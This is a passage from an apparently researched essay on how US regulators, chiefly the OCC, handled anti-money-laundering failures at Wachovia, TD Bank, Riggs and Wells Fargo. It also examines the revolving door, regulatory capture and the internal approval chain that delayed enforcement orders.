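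Wachovia began closing some exchange-house accounts in April and May 2007, as pressure from the prosecutors grew. In December it stopped taking Majapara's bulk cash, and around the turn of the year it cut off its remaining exchange houses. By then two other banks had settled with prosecutors over AML failures. One of them, Union Bank of California, had served a Mexican exchange house through which drug suspects moved millions of dollars. No public evidence suggests that the OCC pushed Wachovia to leave the exchange-house business.

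The OCC conducted what FinCEN called a parallel examination and investigation, but neither agency published when it began. The earliest public sign of OCC interest in the exchange houses is a report in The Observer that OCC officials studied suspicious activity reports by Martin Woods, a Wachovia compliance officer in London, after he approached the DEA in late 2007. By then, the criminal investigation had been running for more than two years. The OCC may have raised the subject with Wachovia earlier in confidential letters that have never been made public.

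The Federal Reserve also had a reason to ask about Wachovia's controls in October 2008, when Wells Fargo needed its approval to buy the bank, which was close to failing. Newspapers had reported the criminal investigation six months earlier. In *Legal Developments* (2009), the Federal Reserve said it had considered both companies' AML records and the OCC's experience with them, and it named no problem at Wachovia. The OCC did not object to the sale. This is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the Federal Reserve was acting in an emergency and a healthier bank was about to take over Wachovia's management.

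### The missing review of the OCC

There appears to be no public review of the OCC's work at Wachovia comparable to the Senate report on HSBC, whether from the Senate, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (which Congress set up to study the 2008 crisis) or an inspector general. Such reviews were possible, as the Treasury Department's inspector general had shown in August 2006 by reporting that the OCC had taken no formal enforcement action against Wells Fargo for significant BSA deficiencies.

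Without a review, two accounts fit the facts. OCC examiners may have missed the exchange-house accounts, perhaps because they relied on the bank's auditors or never tested scanned checks. Or they may have found the problems in 2005 or 2006, written MRAs and failed to get anything stronger approved, as happened at HSBC. Failing to detect a problem calls for a different remedy than failing to act on it. People who cite Wachovia as proof that the OCC ignored its own examiners, or that the examiners missed the problems, are going beyond the evidence.

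### An order for a business that had closed

The OCC signed a cease and desist order and a $50 million penalty order against Wachovia on March 12, 2010, more than two years after the bank had dropped the exchange houses. The OCC's *Consent Order for a Civil Money Penalty* (2010) found that the bank had "recklessly engaged in unsafe or unsound banking practices", mainly from 2005 to 2007. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied this to the OCC, but it admitted the facts in its agreement with prosecutors.

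To address the defects, the order barred Wachovia from setting its monitoring software to suit the number of staff it had. The bank also needed the OCC's consent before it returned to international bulk cash or took on new foreign money-service businesses, and it had to submit a plan within 90 days to repair its controls over foreign correspondents. By the time of the settlement, it had already spent $42 million improving its compliance program, according to Media Awareness Project's *Wachovia Settles Money-Laundering Case*.

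Wachovia also forfeited $110 million, matching the drug proceeds that investigators had traced. FinCEN imposed a $110 million penalty, its largest up to then, but counted the forfeiture as payment, so the bank paid $160 million in all. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charge for 12 months and to drop it if the bank complied. Wells Fargo was planning to merge Wachovia into its own national bank as early as March 20, 2010, eight days after the OCC signed the order. The order bound Wachovia's successors, so Wells Fargo became responsible for the fixes it required.

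## What did regulators know about TD Bank before its 2024 guilty plea?

TD Bank is the American arm of Toronto-Dominion, Canada's second-largest bank, and has more than 1,100 branches along the East Coast. The failures at HSBC and Wachovia mainly involved money sent by other financial firms, whereas TD's worst customers brought bags of cash into its branches or emptied their accounts from cash machines in Colombia. On October 10, 2024, TD became the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*.

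By the time TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, the OCC had been criticizing its transaction monitoring for 11 years. OCC examiners knew the monitoring system was outdated and had told the bank to fix specific parts of it. They apparently did not know until very late that the system ignored most of the bank's transactions.

The evidence comes mainly from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted, and from FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), much of which the bank neither admitted nor denied. Both documents were written to show what the bank did wrong, so they mention examiners mostly where the bank ignored or misinformed them. The findings in the OCC's order don't mention the agency's earlier examinations.

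### Eleven years of criticism

In September 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined TD Bank a combined $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious transactions on time, after a Florida lawyer ran a Ponzi scheme through its accounts. The bank's software had produced plenty of alerts, and FinCEN blamed much of the failure on poorly trained staff.

The OCC also saw a problem with the software that year. A monitoring system works by comparing transactions with rules, which banks call scenarios, such as a limit on how much cash an account can take in over a few days. The OCC told TD Bank that it needed a procedure for adding scenarios as risks changed. More criticisms followed:

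| Year | What the OCC told the bank | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Set up procedures for adding scenarios | Drafted them in 2017 but never finished the draft, and had no comprehensive framework until September 2021 |
| 2015 | Monitor high-risk customers more closely | Began work in 2016, shelved it that October, revived it in early 2017 and shelved it again, partly because of cost |
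| 2018 | Its delivery of AML technology was insufficient, and delays lay behind nearly all its outstanding AML problems | Finished a software upgrade in December 2019, two years late, then began looking for a replacement system |

The second row is the most damaging for the OCC. TD Bank applied the same scenarios and dollar limits to precious-metals dealers and money transmitters as to other customers. During the 2017, 2018 and 2019 examinations, its managers told the OCC that stricter scenarios were in development, but the bank never introduced them.

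Under section 1818(s), an uncorrected problem is one of the grounds on which the OCC must issue an order. By 2019, four years after the OCC's instruction on high-risk customers, the bank had made no progress on it. Unless the OCC had framed the instruction as a suggestion, it seems to have been required to issue an order. The OCC may have taken confidential steps in these years, but it issued no public AML order against the bank until October 2024. Thomas Curry had promised the Senate before all of this that the OCC would escalate faster.

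The bank gave a budget rule priority over the OCC's criticisms. Under the rule, which executives called the "flat cost paradigm", no department's spending was supposed to grow from year to year. According to the Department of Justice, the bank spent less on its US AML program in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In their self-assessments, the group's head of AML and the officer responsible for the US program both listed keeping to the flat budget as an achievement.

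In its plea, the bank admitted that from January 2014 to October 2023 it willfully failed to fix known defects. According to prosecutors, it added no monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN counted a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, so the bank may have stopped adding them a little later than prosecutors thought. From 2018 to 2022, it tested the dollar limits in only one of its roughly 40 scenarios to see whether they were set sensibly.

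### What the system left out

A bigger problem than the outdated scenarios was that TD Bank didn't feed all its transactions into the monitoring system, and a scenario can't catch a transaction the system never receives. The bank had restricted what it fed in since it installed the software in 2008, and from about 2011 it left out whole categories. The largest was domestic automated clearing house (ACH) payments, the electronic transfers that carry most wages and bill payments between US banks.

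| Type of transaction | How much went unmonitored | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic ACH payments | 98% or more | About 2011 to 2024 |
| Checks, including scanned checks | Nearly all | About 2011 to 2024 |
| Transfers between accounts at TD Bank | Apparently all | About 2011 to 2024 |
| Other funds transfers, including foreign debit card purchases | About half | 2012 to 2024 |
| Zelle, a person-to-person payment service | Nearly all of more than $75 billion | 2017 to 2023 |
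| Venmo, PayPal and similar services | More than $100 billion | 2012 to 2024 |

In 2011 the bank also switched off its monitoring scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on. They stayed off until late 2022.

From January 1, 2018 to April 12, 2024, TD Bank did not monitor 92% of its transactions, about 14.6 billion out of some 15.9 billion. Those transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value, which implies a total of about $24.7 trillion. The bank monitored only 8% of transactions but about a quarter of the money, because the transactions it monitored were larger, averaging roughly $5,000 each against $1,250 for the rest. The Department of Justice's case summary combined the 92% and the $18.3 trillion, the best-known figures in the case, so a reader could easily conclude that the bank had monitored only 8% of the money.

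The $18.3 trillion understates how much the bank failed to monitor, because prosecutors counted only from 2018 and the gap began at least seven years earlier. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, such as wages, rent and bills. Prosecutors traced about $671 million in laundering.

People inside the bank knew about the gap. Employees proposed a monitoring scenario for domestic ACH payments in 2012, and an executive rejected it. Another employee raised ACH payments and checks with supervisors in 2019 and 2020, without success. In 2017 the bank recorded in an internal assessment that it had "no active ACH monitoring" for domestic payments. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH as covered, because the system screened the small international portion and nobody tested the rest.

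### What branch staff could see

Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through TD Bank between January 2018 and February 2021, some of it from drug sales. He tried many banks and told investigators that TD's policies were by far the most permissive.

He used accounts in the names of other people and of shell companies, many of them supposedly in the clothing trade. He brought cash to the counter, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and had the staff turn it into wires or official bank checks, which the bank guarantees. Until April 2021, customers could buy an official check with cash without depositing it, so the purchase never appeared on an account statement.

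On July 21, 2020, a security camera at a branch in midtown Manhattan photographed Sze handing over $372,000 while the account's owner sat in the background. He took another $290,000 to a second branch the same day and got 14 official checks from the two visits. He also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions.

TD Bank staff recognized the money laundering. In August 2020 one branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". Later that year a manager begged his regional superiors to act because his tellers were uncomfortable handling the money. In February 2021 an employee asked how buying more than $1 million in official checks with cash was not money laundering, and a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is".

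Some branch employees reported Sze's network to the bank's AML staff, though far less often than they should have. The team handling these reports was understaffed and had a backlog. So in August 2020 a manager approved a procedure for telling branches to stop sending repeat reports about the same customers unless the activity changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean the bank was comfortable with the activity.

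The bank's senior AML officer in the United States had the information too. Throughout 2020 she received regular reports on the bank's biggest users of cash and official checks, which repeatedly included accounts linked to Sze. In February 2020 two of his companies bought $8.5 million in official checks, nearly all with cash. She told investigators that she had not read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were also getting them, but she was the only recipient. FinCEN found that her only comment on the reports was a request to receive them less often.

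Banks must also tell FinCEN about every cash transaction above $10,000 and name the person who carried it out. TD's form automatically filled in the account holder's details, and employees often left the form as it was. As a result, 564 reports covering about $413 million failed to name Sze as the person who carried out the transactions. The authorities had records of the cash but with the wrong people listed, and investigators wasted time on those people.

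Prosecutors calculated that one of the cash scenarios the bank had switched off would have produced 271 alerts on business accounts that Sze's network controlled.

### What examiners found and what they missed

OCC examiners had correctly identified three defects: the bank could not add scenarios, it treated high-risk customers like other customers, and its technology projects ran late. No public evidence suggests that the examiners knew about the switched-off cash scenarios or the branch employees who took bribes. The excluded transactions are the most important thing they missed, and the bank deserves much of the blame for that. FinCEN found that the bank's managers did not tell any of its AML supervisors about the nature and extent of the gaps.

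Some of what managers told the OCC was misleading. In July 2021 they told examiners that the bank was monitoring Zelle payments with two scenarios. The scenarios had been written for wires, and flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days. Prosecutors concluded that the scenarios covered activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". This slightly overstates the case, since a customer could have triggered an alert by sending more than $9,000 over four days, but the bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month.

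In September 2019, a committee of senior executives learned that TD Bank had never given about 1.6 million customers a risk score. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against a special effort to score them and discussed the need for staff to "align on messaging to regulators".

Still, examiners could have checked some of what the bank told them. If they had asked for the dollar limits in the Zelle scenarios, the mismatch would have been obvious. They also had the power to read the 2017 assessment, which clearly recorded the ACH gap. It is not known whether they ever asked for the limits or the assessment. Karen Petrou, a banking consultant interviewed after the plea for Campbell's *TD money-laundering scandal puts supervision back under the microscope*, argued that FinCEN's order was full of red flags that examiners should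 have caught years earlier. Her criticism is fair for Zelle and the high-risk customers. It is harder to judge for ACH after 2017, when the bank's own paperwork was wrong.

The gap surfaced because the bank was replacing its software. In the summer of 2023, a consultant warned that the new system would produce many more alerts, partly because it would take in checks and more wires. One manager wrote of a "significant difference" between the two systems. Executives received at least four presentations on the subject between August 2023 and February 2024, but they didn't tell regulators or put temporary controls in place. They acted only after a regulator, which FinCEN did not name, became aware of the gap. The regulator probably found out in early 2024, since prosecutors' count of unmonitored transactions stops that April.

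### Did supervisors or criminal investigators act first?

Criminal investigators were ahead of the bank on all three laundering networks in the case. Sze pleaded guilty in February 2022. Two months later, law enforcement alerted TD Bank to a group of supposed jewelry and precious-metals companies, which had moved nearly $120 million through their accounts in 13 months. The bank filed its first suspicious activity report on them only after that alert. The third network withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia, with help from branch employees who provided accounts and debit cards in exchange for bribes. The bank identified none of the five employees involved until police arrested one of them in October 2023, although its own analysts had recommended in 2019 that it look for "inside jobs."

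FinCEN found, however, that by February 2023 the bank had long known that regulators and law enforcement were scrutinizing its AML practices. In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that concern about those practices had helped end the bank's planned purchase of First Horizon, another US bank, according to a headline that Senator Warren's office (2024) cited in a letter to the Justice Department. If the report was right, regulators were already imposing consequences on the bank for its failures 17 months before they issued an order.

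It is unclear who first investigated the bank's program as a whole. FinCEN said only that its own investigation did not begin with a disclosure by the bank. Investigators exposed the launderers, and a regulator forced the bank to deal with the unmonitored transactions. The OCC issued its public order on the same day as the guilty plea, much as it had issued its order against Wachovia alongside a criminal settlement.

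The Federal Reserve, which oversaw the bank's parent companies, barely appears in the record of events before 2024. Prosecutors listed the OCC, FinCEN, the bank's auditors and outside consultants as having repeatedly warned TD Bank about its monitoring, but did not list the Federal Reserve.

### The 2024 orders

TD Bank and its parent companies agreed to pay about $3 billion in all. The Justice Department took about $1.89 billion. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty but credited $543 million of other payments against it. The OCC imposed $450 million and the Federal Reserve imposed $123.5 million. The bank also had to accept an independent monitor.

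The OCC's order may matter more than the fines. It caps the bank's total assets at their September 30, 2024 level. If the bank misses its deadline for repairs, the OCC can make it cut those assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of noncompliance. Before paying a dividend, the board must certify that the repairs have enough money and staff. These terms target the flat budget, because delay now keeps the bank from growing as well as risking another fine.

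The bank nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024 and began introducing its new monitoring system that August. Governance Intelligence's *TD Bank earnings reflect price governance and AML oversight failures*, an article on the bank's later year-end results, described the asset cap and the monitorship as in force. The cap stays until the OCC ends the order.

### Has anyone reviewed the supervisors?

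No Treasury inspector general review of the OCC's work at TD Bank has come to light. It is less clear whether the Federal Reserve's inspector general, GAO or a congressional committee has examined federal supervision of the bank. Without such a review, outsiders can't tell what the OCC's examiners proposed between 2015 and 2023 or whether anyone rejected their recommendations. Senate investigators established both in the HSBC case.

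In April 2016, the Treasury inspector general began a related audit of how the OCC supervised US branches of foreign banks, including its AML examinations of them. The office terminated the audit in May 2025, nine years later (Battle 2025, *Termination Memorandum*). The audit would not have covered TD Bank, because TD Bank is a foreign-owned US bank, not a branch of a foreign bank.

The best-known criticism from Congress is about the prosecutors. In an October 2024 letter, Senator Warren's office objected that the Justice Department had charged no senior executives and had picked charges that protected the bank's charter. When a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the OCC must give notice that it intends to revoke the charter and must schedule a hearing. TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy, which does not trigger that duty, and its holding company pleaded guilty to the program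 failures. The letter called this "absurd legal gymnastics", which is one senator's view of the charges rather than a finding about supervision. It called the OCC's asset cap appropriate but faulted the agency on a different matter, citing a press report that in 2017 the OCC had reprimanded TD Bank privately, without a fine, after employees opened accounts for customers without their permission.

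## Did examiners' ties to banks weaken supervision?

One common explanation for lenient supervision is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it supervises. Examiners may spend years inside one bank, get to know its managers and hope to work there one day. Riggs, a Washington bank whose parent company had about $6.3 billion in assets, is an obvious test because the official who led the OCC's examinations of the bank later went to work there.

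Riggs is also unusually well documented. The main account is *Money Laundering and Foreign Corruption* (2004), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff reviewed more than 60 boxes of OCC examination papers for it.

### Riggs and its two worst customers

Riggs specialized in banking for embassies. It held accounts for more than 95% of the foreign missions in Washington, and often for their countries' politicians too.

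One of these politicians was Augusto Pinochet, Chile's dictator until 1990. Riggs's leaders solicited his business, and from 1994 to 2002 the bank held $4 million to $8 million for him at a time. Senate staff first counted at least six accounts, but a later Senate report raised the number to 28, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. Riggs set up offshore shell companies for Pinochet and moved $1.6 million out of London while he was detained there and subject to a court order attaching his accounts. In December 2000 it changed the name on his personal account from "Augusto Pinochet Ugarte" to "A. Ugarte".

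The bank also hid him from the OCC. When examiners asked in 2000 for a list of accounts belonging to political figures, the bank left him off. Examiners found his accounts by chance in 2002, during another examination.

Equatorial Guinea, an oil-producing country in Central Africa, was Riggs's largest customer by 2003. The government, its officials and their families had more than 60 accounts and certificates of deposit, holding $400 million to $700 million at a time. Over three years Riggs accepted nearly $13 million in cash for accounts that the president and his wife controlled. Two of the deposits were $3 million each, or about 60 pounds of cash. The bank also wired more than $35 million from the country's oil account to two companies whose owners it did not know. It rated none of the country's accounts high-risk until October 2003.

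Riggs later pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions in both sets of accounts and agreed to a $16 million fine, according to the Justice Department.

### Years of promises

OCC examiners had been finding the underlying problems since 1997. They wrote about 20 detailed reports and memoranda on Riggs's AML program and found major deficiencies in nearly every examination. Even so, they rated the program positively overall in every examination before 2002. OCC staff told the Senate that they gave these ratings mainly because the bank's managers had promised to fix the problems.

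| Year | What examiners found | How the OCC responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Weak controls and training, and no system for spotting suspicious wires | Rated the program satisfactory |
| 2000 | Repeat problems, and high-risk accounts that the bank was not properly monitoring | Rated the program satisfactory |
| 2001 | Serious deficiencies in three examinations, including one in London | Decided against enforcement and put stronger language in its annual report |
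| 2002 | The hidden Pinochet accounts | Took no enforcement action |
| 2003 | Serious failures in the handling of Saudi accounts | Issued its first order |
| 2004 | Misconduct in the Equatorial Guinea accounts, and breaches of the first order | Issued a second order and a $25 million fine |

R. Ashley Lee, the examiner-in-charge from 1998 to 2002, later defended the 2000 rating. He told Senate staff that Riggs planned to fix the deficiencies and already had the necessary systems but was not using them.

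Lee also influenced the decision in 2001. A committee of the OCC's top supervision and enforcement officials met that June to consider acting against Riggs. Lee advised against formal action because the bank had largely dealt with the London problems and its managers were committed to correcting the rest. The committee agreed. Its minutes dated the problems to 2000, although examiners had reported similar ones since 1997.

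The first order came only after November 2002, when newspapers reported allegations that money from a Saudi embassy account at Riggs had benefited two of the September 11 hijackers. The OCC told the Senate that it learned of the concerns from the press.

### The Pinochet file

In July 2002 two OCC examiners, Joseph Boss and Lois Trojan, finished a memorandum on the Pinochet accounts. The OCC keeps such memoranda in an electronic database so that anyone supervising the bank can find them, but this one never went in. Both examiners swore that Lee had told them to keep the memorandum and the working papers out of the database.

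Lee denied this under oath at a July 2004 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which published the transcript under the same title as the staff report. He testified that the review was still under way when he stopped supervising Riggs. He said that Boss had preferred to keep the papers off site during the review, and that staff would normally have entered them when it ended.

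On July 15, Boss asked Lee by email where in the database to put "the reference about Pinochet", and Lee answered, "In the April 2002 target", meaning the file of an earlier examination. Staff put a notice there that gave only the location of the paper copies. Lee's choice of file had an innocent explanation, because examiners had first noticed the accounts during the April examination. The email shows that Lee knew about the notice and decided where it went, but not whether he ordered the examiners to keep the memorandum itself out of the database.

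Riggs then approached Lee about a job. He stepped aside from supervising the bank on August 8, 2002, retired from the OCC on October 3 and joined Riggs the same day. The bank's president testified that Riggs wanted its loans reviewed by someone who already knew them, and Lee said he had no responsibility for AML there. In 2004, however, without the clearance that OCC rules required, he attended several meetings where OCC staff discussed the bank's AML problems. Lee said he had deliberately kept silent at these meetings to stay within the rules. OCC staff should have kept him out under the agency's guidance, but they let him attend.

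On July 20, 2004, the OCC asked federal prosecutors to consider whether Lee had broken the law on former employees' dealings with their agency, according to Probe International's *Justice department to probe former examiner at Riggs* (2004). Senator Levin planned to seek a separate referral over the conflicting testimony. Riggs put Lee on paid leave pending the Justice Department's investigation, American Banker's *In Brief* reported. No outcome has come to light, so it remains unclear whose account of the Pinochet file is right.

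The Senate staff concluded that Lee had become "much too close to Riggs". John D. Hawke Jr., then Comptroller of the Currency, had already conceded in June 2004 that "there was a failure of supervision".

The leniency at Riggs began before Lee and continued after him. In 1997, the year before he took over, examiners rated the program satisfactory while listing deficiencies. After he left, the OCC never issued a final report on the Pinochet accounts, and in October 2002 it told the bank's board that AML compliance was satisfactory. In December 2003, five months after the first order, OCC staff told the board that they had found no BSA violations. Lee's successor, Lester Miller, and the deputy comptroller responsible for the bank both thought at first that a fine was unnecessary.

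Senator Peter Fitzgerald observed at the hearing that the OCC got tough only when Miller replaced Lee. He was right about the timing, but press reports on the Saudi accounts appeared that same fall, so it's hard to tell which led to the change.

Lee's superior, John Noonan, had overseen the supervision of Riggs since 1997. In March 2003 Trojan emailed her superiors a list of what the bank had hidden or failed to fix, and asked how many more examinations it would take before the OCC did an exhaustive review. Noonan replied that the "OCC (me)" had failed to make sure the bank finished fixing its problems. Another OCC supervisor told the Senate that the problems had lasted so long because the agency believed the bank's promises.

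### What Congress did about examiners' next jobs

No law had prevented Lee from going straight to Riggs. Federal law restricted former officials' dealings with their old agencies, but it let a bank hire its own examiner. The OCC estimated that once or twice a year, an examiner-in-charge joined the bank he or she had overseen.

Congress added a one-year bar in December 2004. Levin, who sponsored it with Senator Norm Coleman, said it would eliminate the kind of conflict that arose when Lee joined Riggs, according to a news story republished by Global Policy Forum. In August 2005, the federal banking agencies proposed rules to carry out the bar, as the OCC's *Examiner Ethics* (2005) records. They issued final rules that November.

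Section 1820(k) of title 12 of the US Code bars certain senior examiners from accepting pay from a bank they oversaw, or from its holding company, for a year after leaving the agency. The bar covers work as an employee, officer, director or consultant. It applies to senior examiners who had continuing, broad responsibility for that bank for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency. Violators risk removal from the new job or a fine of up to $250,000. The head of the agency can waive the bar in individual cases.

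The bar would have made Lee wait until October 2003, but it is narrow. An examiner can leave for a rival bank the next day, and more junior members of the team can join the bank they have been examining. The bar also generally doesn't cover officials like Noonan, who supervise examiners from an agency office and can do more than an examiner to stop an order. After a year, even the examiner-in-charge can join the bank they examined.

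Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they regulated, PBS reported. Under such a ban, regulators could still hope for jobs elsewhere in the industry. It is disputed whether the hope of a bank job makes regulators lenient.

### Do banks reward leniency or expertise?

*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, sets out competing views of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and banks. Critics believe it distorts regulators' decisions in favor of banks. Others say it helps agencies attract skilled people, who will accept a government salary for a few years if the experience helps them later.

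An examiner who wants a job at a bank should avoid antagonizing banks if they reward leniency, but should look for problems that others have missed if they reward expertise, because a bank in trouble will pay for someone who understands what regulators want. But rewarding expertise also gives regulators a reason to favor complicated rules that only insiders understand.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) ran the main test in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They collected the CVs of more than 35,000 current and former regulators from a professional networking site. Their sample covered the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, a since-abolished regulator of savings banks, and state agencies. About 10% of the people in the sample moved between regulation and industry each year, according to the economist Cochrane (2014).

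Lucca and colleagues then compared these moves with how actively regulators were enforcing the rules in different states. More people left the agencies for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and even more people joined. If banks hired people as a reward for leniency, departures should have risen when enforcement was slack. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the pattern did not fit an exchange of favors but did fit "regulatory schooling", their term for regulators learning skills that banks value.

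This is good evidence against the idea that leniency is the usual route to a bank job. But the study measured flows of people across whole states, so it would not detect an examiner who went easy on one future employer while colleagues were strict elsewhere. It also did not look at AML separately. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers described their goals as modest and noted that the debate had mostly relied on anecdotes about regulators who left around the time of apparent failures; Lee's move to Riggs is one such anecdote.

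Other research mostly supports the same conclusion. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster reported in 2017 that financial firms tended to become less risky after hiring former regulators, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms hire them to get away with taking more risk.

*Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal with Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, tested leniency more directly. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which let the study compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often, and banks failed more often where the state regulator was more lenient. Examiners applying the same rules can evidently be much more or less strict depending on which agency they work for. But the study found no support for the revolving door as the reason. It attributed the gap to the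 greater weight that state regulators gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. The study covered CAMELS ratings rather than AML, and it excluded the OCC because that agency does not supervise state-chartered banks.

Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* warns that limits on moving to industry could also make it harder for agencies to attract and keep good people. It reports that 88% of the people who started working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, against 64% of those who started in 2008, and that the most educated tended to leave soonest. A lifetime ban would presumably hurt recruitment and retention more than a one-year bar that covers only senior examiners and a single bank.

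GAO reviewed the safeguards against capture at the Federal Reserve in 2017 and at the OCC in 2019. It concluded that both agencies had relevant policies but could do more to protect their examiners' independence. Because GAO was reviewing safeguards, its findings don't show how often captured examiners were lenient with a bank.

### Fees and charters

Apart from its employees' careers, an agency's funding can also give it a reason to please banks. The OCC gets no annual appropriation from Congress. Most of its money comes from assessments that it charges national banks twice a year, and larger banks pay more. If a bank switches to a state charter, it pays a state regulator instead, so an agency that depends on these fees has a financial reason not to drive large banks away. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve are less exposed to this pressure. Banks pay the FDIC for deposit insurance whichever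 charter they hold, and the Federal Reserve covers its costs from its own earnings.

Some rules limit this pressure. The OCC sets its assessments by a published schedule, so an examiner can't bargain over them, and banks with poor composite ratings pay a surcharge. Congress also restricted charter changes in 2010. A bank under a formal order or a memorandum of understanding on a significant supervisory matter generally can't switch charters unless its regulators accept a plan for dealing with the problem. This restriction would have complicated HSBC's move to a national charter in 2004, when it was still under its agreement over AML. But an MRA doesn't trigger the restriction, so a bank whose regulator issues only MRAs can still switch.

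In the years of the HSBC case, the OCC cited AML pillar violations far less often than the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. Examiners' prospects of future jobs at banks explain this agency-wide difference poorly. Fees could help explain it, because the OCC had the most to lose if a bank changed its charter. But there is no evidence that the OCC adopted its policy against such citations to keep banks from leaving.

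The Riggs case counts against the idea that fees were decisive. Riggs was a mid-size bank whose fees can't have mattered much to the OCC's budget, yet the OCC was as patient with it as it later was with HSBC. The Senate staff who investigated HSBC had access to internal OCC papers, and none of the five weaknesses they identified concerned fees, charters or future jobs.

### How much of the record does capture explain?

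Riggs is the only one of the four banks with public evidence of a compromising personal tie. There, Boss, Trojan and their colleagues documented the failures accurately, and the resistance to strong action came from the examiner-in-charge and officials above him. The examiners at HSBC reported many problems and twice asked for an order, which their agency did not issue. If they had been going easy on the bank to get jobs there, we would expect them to have reported few problems and resisted strong action. At TD Bank, the OCC kept criticizing the monitoring system for years. Nobody outside the agency knows what the examiners at Wachovia recommended.

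Even at Riggs, Lee's tie to the bank explains only part of what happened. It may explain the missing Pinochet memorandum, if the two examiners' account is right, and it may have influenced Lee's advice in 2001. But there is no evidence that Riggs had offered him anything by then, and the committee could have rejected his advice.

A weaker form of capture, which requires no job offer, fits more of the record. An examiner who spends years alongside a bank's managers, hearing their plans and watching them hire consultants and buy software, may start giving them credit for effort rather than results. At Riggs, OCC officials accepted promises of repairs year after year, and TD Bank's managers later made similar promises to examiners. The Treasury's inspector general also found that the OCC had made a mistake at Wells Fargo similar to its handling of Riggs, according to American Banker's *Treasury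 IG Faults OCC on Wells BSA Compliance*.

This kind of sympathy is hard to separate from the OCC's ordinary preference for letting banks fix problems before the agency escalates, because both lead officials to accept a plan in place of a repair. Rotating examiners might reduce the sympathy, but it would do little about the preference, which a new examiner would inherit along with the bank's latest plan. Most of the delay at the four banks can be explained without assuming that any official wanted a job at a bank. The senior officials who accepted Riggs's promises in 2001 worked in Washington, not on site at the bank, and there is no evidence that any of them hoped to work for it.

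## Why did repeated warnings so rarely become enforcement orders?

An OCC examiner can criticize a bank but cannot order it to do anything. An order needs support from several layers of managers and lawyers, and a case can stop at any layer. Another MRA needs much less support, because the examiner-in-charge can put it in the next supervisory letter.

### The people who must agree

The Treasury's inspector general set out the chain for large banks in an August 2006 audit of how the OCC had supervised Wells Fargo. In 2005 it ran roughly as follows:

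| Who | What they do | How a case can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Document a problem and classify it | They call it a weakness, not a violation |
| Examiner-in-charge | Recommends an enforcement action | He or she advises patience, as at Riggs in 2001 |
| Large Bank Review Team | Checks that AML conclusions are consistent across large banks | It decides the evidence does not amount to a program violation |
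| OCC lawyers | Write the memorandum proposing an action | They find the legal case too weak, or rewrite it |
| Washington Supervision Review Committee | Reviews the facts and any policy concerns | It advises against the action |
| Senior deputy comptroller for large banks | Makes the final decision | He or she picks a milder action |

Each of these checks is reasonable, since an order is a serious step that the OCC may have to defend before a judge. But they mostly restrain action, because an order needs support at every level, while an examiner-in-charge who decides to wait usually needs nobody's permission. If each of the five levels above the examiners backed four proposals in five, independently of the others, only about a third of proposals would become orders, even though nobody in the chain was especially lenient.

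### How Wells Fargo avoided a public order

Wells Fargo, then the country's fifth-largest bank, is the best-documented case of senior agency officials stopping an enforcement order. Examiners had reported problems with its AML program since 1999, including weak internal controls, inadequate independent testing and failures to file suspicious activity reports. Most details are blacked out in the published audit, so outsiders can't judge how bad the program was.

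After a spring 2004 examination of Wells Fargo, the OCC's examiner-in-charge recommended strong formal action. Senior officials agreed, and on December 2, acting Comptroller Julie Williams, acting chief counsel Dan Stipano and the senior deputy comptroller for large banks concluded that the bank had violated the AML program rule. When the bank disputed the findings in January 2005, Stipano wrote that its response was "not very convincing" and that the OCC needed to move ahead.

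On February 3 the OCC told the bank that it intended to issue a cease and desist order. The next day an OCC lawyer completed a memorandum recommending the order, and the review committee was due to consider the memorandum on February 10. On February 9 the bank's chief executive, Richard Kovacevich, came to Washington and met Williams and two other senior officials. One of the officials then had the case taken off the next day's agenda.

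The inspector general's auditors found no written record of the meeting. The senior deputy comptroller told them Kovacevich had complained that the OCC was denying the bank due process. In response to the complaint, the OCC had an examiner from outside the case review what the agency had told Wells Fargo over the previous five years. The examiner concluded that the bank could have received a "mixed message", mainly because the OCC's annual reports to the board had discussed compliance in general without citing the AML deficiencies. The bank also sent a second response, which repeated its January arguments in a chart.

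In March the senior deputy comptroller decided that there was no program violation after all, and told Kovacevich. The formal recommendation came later. On April 12 the same lawyer completed a new memorandum, which differed from the first in several ways:

- In February she had written that the bank failed to implement its AML program. In April she described weaknesses in how it had implemented the program and called them too minor for formal action.
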